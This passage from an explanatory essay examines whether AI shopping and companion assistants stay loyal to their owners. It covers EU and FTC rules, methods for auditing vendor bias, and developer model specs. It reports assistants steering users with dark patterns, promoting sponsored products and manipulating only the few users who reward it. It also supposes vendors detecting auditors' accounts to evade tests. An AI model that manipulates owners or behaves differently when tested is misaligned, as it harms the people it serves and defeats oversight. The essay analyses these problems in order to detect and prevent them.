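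The proposal assumes that an assistant following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. An American appeals court took a similar view in August 2026, when it lifted an order that Amazon had won against the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under federal computer crime law, the user directing the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems. Both approaches make it harder to treat the assistant as an unrelated third party in the transaction, though neither guarantees that it is loyal to the consumer.

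A separate enforcement reform that the Commission proposed at the same time would let it fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for certain widespread violations, according to *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026). For a company with $200 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $12 billion, almost five times what Amazon paid over Prime.

### Critics on both sides

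Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy advisor at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list of banned dark patterns but thinks the off switch leaves too much to users. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that frustrate people until politicians weaken the rules. The Commission considered having companies turn off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because of concern about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

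The research on defaults supports her, because an off switch will not help owners who never think about it. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. That figure is weaker support, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action.

In a statement from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, calls "addictive design" a made-up category (ITIF, 2026). He argues that there is no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that the proposal confuses addiction with attention. He also asks why it doesn't include books and television, if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "excessive" use.

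He is right that "excessive" needs a standard, and a regulator who set one by personal taste would be imposing their own view of when people should go to bed. But a switch can be justified without a medical diagnosis. In the time-limit experiment, most people who could limit their own phone use kept doing so, which is good evidence that many want help stopping. A switch that adults can leave alone also interferes much less than a ban would with people who are happy reading long novels or talking late at night.

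Some experts who broadly support the proposal want it to go further. Busch, a law professor, calls it the biggest reform of European consumer law in 20 years, but points out that its protection for free trials would not cover a trial that costs one euro. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not include it.

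The definition of vulnerability could matter a great deal for assistants. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, distress, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Sibony and colleagues welcome the proposal's recognition of personal circumstances as well as age and disability, but the proposal requires personal circumstances to be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The definition might cover an owner grieving for a parent, but probably not one who is tired at eleven at night.

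### The FTC and companies that "alter or steer"

The US FTC proposed a policy statement in 2026 on companies that "alter or steer" the outputs of their AI systems. Such statements explain how the agency interprets existing law and don't create new offenses. The idea is promising for shopping assistants. Suppose a vendor presents its assistant as giving honest advice but secretly instructs it to favor a sponsor. The FTC could call that deceptive even if every sentence the assistant wrote was true, because the steering matters to the owner's decision and the owner doesn't know about it.

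One could object that the phrase describes everything a vendor does. Training alters a model's outputs, and so do instructions to discourage self-harm or to stop flattering people, as when OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to make GPT-4o less sycophantic. A sensible policy would have to distinguish between steering that makes the product safer or better and steering that conflicts with what the vendor has led owners to expect.

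People also disagree about the purpose of the FTC's statement on AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to explain how its ban on deception applies to AI, including when the ban overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Supporters of state chatbot rules have reason to worry that companies will use the statement against those rules, and can object that an agency can't override a state law just by publishing its opinion. Others may object on free speech grounds to a federal agency judging which answers a company has improperly altered, particularly on political subjects.

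Even a narrow version might have little effect if disclosure satisfied it. A vendor could add a line to its terms of service saying that commercial relationships may influence recommendations. Few owners would read it, and those who did still wouldn't know which recommendations had been influenced.

### Proving what an assistant said, and why

Most of the rules and cases described here depend on an investigator being able to find what broke the rules and show it to a court. The FTC could reproduce Amazon's cancellation pages, and Epic's charges appeared on card statements. But an assistant may write a different appeal for every owner, and the appeal that changed an owner's mind could be a single warm sentence in a long and useful conversation.

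A saved transcript would show what the assistant wrote, but not that the owner would otherwise have canceled, which the AI Act requires a regulator to prove, or that the vendor had rewarded such replies in training. To find out whether the appeal kept owners from canceling, an investigator would have to compare many owners who had received it with many who had not. Usually only the vendor can make that comparison.

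Harm that builds up slowly is harder still. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but months of them might lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. He notes that the KIDS Act's article on companions does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce this behavior without anyone designing it.

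Regulators can get information that the conversations alone don't reveal. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The FTC can demand such answers without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. It could similarly ask the vendor in the cancellation example how it scored conversations with departing subscribers, and whether it tested several appeals and kept the one after which the fewest people left.

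## How can an assistant's loyalty be tested and protected?

The FTC can order a vendor to explain how it scores conversations, but it can't do so for every assistant. An honest vendor may also want to show that its assistant is loyal before anyone claims otherwise. Outsiders can test whether an assistant favors its vendor, and the vendor can run experiments to learn whether owners consider themselves better off with a feature.

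### An audit from outside

Suppose a researcher suspects that an assistant favors headphones from its vendor's own store. Frequent recommendations of those headphones would prove little, since they may be good. The researcher therefore writes pairs of requests that differ only in the vendor's stake. Both requests in a pair ask the assistant to choose between headphone models A and B, with the same prices, delivery times and reviews, but the vendor's store sells A in one request and B in the other. An assistant that served only its owner would pick A about equally often in both cases.

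The researcher should start each request from a fresh account and shuffle the order of the products, because models favor some positions on a page. It also matters where the test takes place. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI shopping advice tests models through the API instead of the apps that consumers use. Such a test can miss what the vendor adds in the app, such as private instructions or a short list of retailers.

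The auditor then has to decide which replies count as recommendations. Under the scoring guide in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), a reply that endorses a product counts even if it adds a generic caveat such as "test it yourself". The auditor should also record how many words and warnings each product gets, since chatbots in the book experiment promoted sponsored books partly by being lukewarm about the others. An AI model can grade thousands of replies, but people should check a sample of its grades because *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) cites evidence that reordering the candidates can reverse such a grader's decision.

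### How many requests it takes

Suppose the assistant recommends a product 20% of the time when its vendor has no stake in it and 25% of the time when it does. The auditor wants a test at 5% significance, which would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. The auditor also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Write p(1) and p(2) for the two rates. The number of requests needed in each group is then approximately

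(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1)(1 − p(1)) + p(2)(1 − p(2))] / (p(2) − p(1))²

= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025

≈ 1,090.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small tilt requires a large sample.

| Rate without a stake | Rate with a stake | Requests per group |
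|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |

The formula assumes that each request is independent. Asking one question 1,090 times would give a precise result for that question alone, so the auditor needs many products and wordings. Matching the requests can reduce the number needed, because differences between products partly cancel out.

A program could easily send 2,180 requests, but an owner who made 200 purchases a year would take almost 11 years to make that many and still couldn't switch the vendor's stake on and off.

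### Steering that only one owner sees

An average can hide steering aimed at a few people. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. Suppose an assistant always recommended its vendor's product to 2% of owners and recommended it to everyone else at the usual 20% rate. The overall rate would be 21.6%, and an auditor would need about 10,100 requests per group to detect the difference. That would be enough only if the test accounts included the kind of person the assistant targets, and an account with a week of invented history may not resemble any real owner's.

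*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a business gives its chatbot a goal that customers can't see, and an auditor must detect it from the outside. The researchers built a dataset of 15 models from five families for this purpose. AI chatbot plugins already run on more than 10,000 websites, according to the paper. But a customer service chatbot usually knows much less about the person than an ambient assistant does.

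An auditor could test how an assistant treats a particular owner by copying the assistant and its memory, with the owner's consent. The auditor could then put all 2,180 requests to the copy and vary only the vendor's stake. The vendor would have to cooperate, because the model and memory usually sit on its servers.

Asking an assistant whether it favors its vendor is not an adequate test of its loyalty. *Where the Evidence Lives* explains that an assistant's description of itself depends on its instructions and training, so the paper audits records of what the system did. For purchases, a useful record would include the options the assistant rejected, the vendor's instructions at the time and any payment from the seller.

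A vendor could also recognize an auditor's accounts and treat them better than those of real owners. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully turned on the emissions controls only during them. Auditors can make this harder by recruiting real owners who agree to share their conversations, though those owners would give up some privacy.

### An experiment by the vendor

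An outside audit can detect a biased recommendation, but not whether owners are glad to receive messages late at night. A vendor can find out by withholding those messages from a randomly chosen group of owners for three months. Random selection should make this group otherwise similar to the owners who still get them.

Vendors already run experiments like this, but they often judge the results by use. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update known as HH showed that people preferred it and came back more often. A better test would also ask both groups about regret, whether they met goals they had written down beforehand, and whether they wanted to continue. The results might look like this invented example:

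| | Messages on | Messages held back |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per evening | 40 | 25 |
| Regretted at least one evening last week | 30% | 20% |
| Met their own goal for sleep | 45% | 55% |
| Wanted to continue with the same setting | 70% | 65% |

The answers about regret and sleep favor withholding the messages, although a vendor that looked only at minutes of use would keep them on. Willingness to continue doesn't show which setting is better, because most people in each group want to keep the one they have, as we would expect from research on defaults. The vendor could reasonably turn the messages off by default and offer them to anyone who wants them.

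The survey would miss owners who had already quit because the messages annoyed them, so the vendor should try to reach everyone it originally assigned to either group. The messages may also have changed some owners' preferences, so both groups could go without them for a few weeks before the final questions. An average improvement in sleep could also hide the fact that a lonely owner valued the messages for company.

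The vendor also chooses the questions and decides whether anyone sees the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns safety and security at leading AI companies, calls for independent auditors and warns that letting companies choose their own has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. It suggests safeguards such as public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits. Loyalty audits would need the same protections, since an auditor that depends on a vendor's fees has a conflict of interest much like the assistant's.

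### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both descriptions address engagement.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* barred the company's models from adopting revenue or upselling as a goal. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money is considering an upgrade for quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described this rule as including a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to judge which time is beneficial, such as whether an owner benefited from talking until one o'clock.

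OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage close to the idea of reflective preference. Under the passage, the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately, since someone might regret sending an angry email. The model can help users reflect, but it should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Under this guidance, an assistant could ask its owner whether to stop for the night, but it could not secretly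 make its replies duller to get the owner to stop.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), covers its general-access models. It says Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Claude should be engaging only in the way a caring friend is. People return to such a friend for the value they get, not out of compulsion.

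Both companies give more freedom to businesses that build products on their models. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, the model should comply when a shop tells it not to mention other stores and to steer customers toward the shop's own products. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow a business's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, but never to manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency.

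These rules are reasonable for a shop's own assistant, because customers expect it to sell the shop's products. They are less clear about an assistant that picks an anniversary restaurant because the restaurant pays a commission. Claude should not withhold information in ways that damage a user's interests, but a vendor could argue that no damage was done if the restaurant was as good as the alternatives. In the book experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both promoted sponsored books when the researchers told them to.

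Models also fall short of how their developers say they behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Newer models may do better. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec and has published tests to track the gap.

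For an ambient assistant, a more lasting limitation is that OpenAI intends the document to describe the model and not the whole product. A vendor's notification schedule, choice of retailers and commission deals could harm an owner's interests even if the model followed every line of the document.

### Promises a vendor can take back

While a public promise lasts, employees and journalists can hold the vendor to it, and the FTC could treat a secret breach as deception. But the vendor can change the promise. Askell and colleagues expect their document to change in important ways. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October revision lets users override a rule on controlling side effects, such as spending money or sending emails, that nobody could override before. This may make little practical difference, but OpenAI didn't need its users' permission to do it.

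Other limits are harder for a vendor to undo, because they rely on technology or on someone else's consent.

| Limit | What the vendor would need in order to undo it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours in the phone's own settings | The owner's agreement to change them | Messages during the day |
| A spending cap at the owner's bank | The owner's agreement to raise it | Small overpayments below the cap |
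| Encryption with a key that only the owner holds | New software or access to the key | Steering by the assistant itself |
| A contract that bars commissions and that the vendor can't change alone | The owner's consent | Breaches that nobody discovers |

Encryption can block one kind of disloyalty and still leave others possible. Once Meta ships the confidential version of Muse that Constantin describes, the company could not use conversations to target ads, even if it later wanted to. But an encrypted assistant could still recommend whichever product earned its vendor the most, and the encryption would keep auditors from finding out unless owners shared their conversations.

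Many consumer contracts let the company change the terms after giving notice, so a promise in the terms of service may be about as easy to revoke as one in a blog post. To make a specific promise binding, the vendor would have to give up the right to change it. For example, it could agree to pass every commission on to the owner. The vendor would then have much less to gain by steering the owner toward one seller, and the owner would have a financial claim if the vendor kept the money.

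### A watchdog beside the conversation

Owners can also get help from a program that the vendor doesn't control. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside a chat while a separate AI model checks each reply for five kinds of dark pattern. When the model finds one, the dog barks, names the suspected pattern and prompts the user to reflect, but it leaves the decision to them.

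The researchers tested it in the trip-planning experiment described earlier, randomly dividing the 150 participants into five groups. The chatbot had instructions to use ten dark patterns. In one, it described a hotel warmly and gave a rival one plain sentence, although the favored hotel had lower ratings and cost more. The researchers counted people who chose the favored hotel as following the steered advice.

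| Protection | Steered advice followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A warning when the pattern appeared | 53.7% |
| The same warning, plus a compulsory written response | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning significantly reduced how often people followed the advice. The other two groups read a briefing on dark patterns before they started, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Making people respond to each warning in writing showed no further benefit. But with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences between the types of warning.

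The simple warning worked even though people in every group rarely flagged manipulation themselves. Perhaps it made people hesitate without helping them work out what was wrong. If so, it might also put them off good advice. A trial with some deliberate false alarms could check for this. People also tend to ignore warnings they see repeatedly, so with an ambient assistant the effect could fade over months.

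A watchdog that reads only the conversation can detect that one hotel got a longer description than another, but it can't detect a commission or the forty pairs of headphones the assistant never mentioned. It would also have access to everything its owner told the assistant. The researchers' prototype sent conversations to their server, but they chose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so that a later version could work on the user's own device.

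A simpler defense is for the owner to ask for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested. A table probably helps because it makes the assistant compare every option on the same terms. The paper identifies harmful sponsored products as a problem for policymakers, because educating users doesn't solve it. A table also can't include products the assistant never searched for, and the owner has to remember to ask for one.

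### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. In "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should have similar duties. Users depend on these companies much as patients depend on doctors, because they reveal a great deal about themselves and can't check what happens to that information. The companies' duties would be narrower than a doctor's. They could still earn money from advertising, but they could not use what they knew about people to betray their trust.

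Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader version in "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law" (2021). They would bar companies from using data or designing technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Because the duty covers design, it could apply to a notification schedule as well as to a leaked message. In "Legislating Data Loyalty" (2022), they suggested adding specific rules for risky activities, including personalization and persuasion.

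Such a duty could address cases that existing laws handle poorly. An owner who overpays by $1.50 eighty times a year would not need to show significant harm from any one purchase. An emotional appeal to a departing subscriber could breach the duty even if it contained nothing false. The main issue would be whether the vendor had put its own gain ahead of the owner's interests, which is close to the objective test for manipulation.

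Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). They pointed out that company directors already have duties to shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with users' interests. They also doubted that the comparison with doctors holds for a company whose basic business is to capture attention and sell it to advertisers. A duty strong enough to protect users would threaten that business. Khan and Pozen worried that the proposal would distract from structural reforms, such as limits on a company's size or on how it makes money.

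Balkin replied in "The Fiduciary Model of Privacy" (2020) that directors must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would take priority over shareholders' interests. He also saw the duty as compatible with stronger competition law. Richards and Hartzog's specific rules partly address the complaint that loyalty is too vague to enforce.

Balkin seems right about shareholders, since every consumer protection law limits what directors can do for shareholders. The objection about business models is harder to answer, but its force depends on the vendor. A company that sells subscriptions could accept a duty of loyalty and keep its main source of income, while one that planned to put advertising inside its assistant's advice could not. An assistant that buys things and sends emails for its owner is also more like a traditional agent than a social network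 is, which strengthens the case for holding its vendor to an agent's standards.

A legal duty to pursue the owner's "best interests" might encourage a vendor to make personal decisions for the owner, such as when to go to bed. A ban on putting the vendor's gain ahead of the owner's aims would be narrower and easier for a court to apply. Either way, someone would have to discover a breach, so the duty would work best with a right to audit.

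### Assistants the owner runs or pays for

An owner could avoid most of these conflicts by running an open-weight model on their own computer. No vendor could then change the assistant overnight, time its messages to get replies or train on its memory. An owner with enough skill could also read every instruction it received.

However, the developer would still have trained the model. If the model had learned to flatter people or to favor its maker's products, as Llama did when DarkBench's researchers asked about chatbots, it would keep those habits. It would also shop on the same websites as any other assistant, with the same pre-ticked boxes and the same products in the top row. And the owner would have to protect a system with access to their email and bank card, a job Meta does for Muse's owners. Most people would probably hire a company to do this, and that company would be a new vendor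 with its own interests.

Paying a vendor for an assistant is easier for an owner than running one, but the vendor can still misread what the owner wants, as with the "smart" pantry. Other forms of payment create other biases. If the vendor received a share of any money the assistant saved, the assistant would have an incentive to find refunds and cheaper tariffs, but also to recommend the cheapest hotel to an owner who wanted a quiet one.

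Even an assistant with no vendor would face an owner who wants different things at different times. Someone who asks at noon for quiet hours may cancel them at midnight, and an obedient assistant would follow both requests. The owner could decide in advance that any change to the quiet hours takes effect the next day, except in emergencies. They could still change their mind, but they would have to do it before they were tired.
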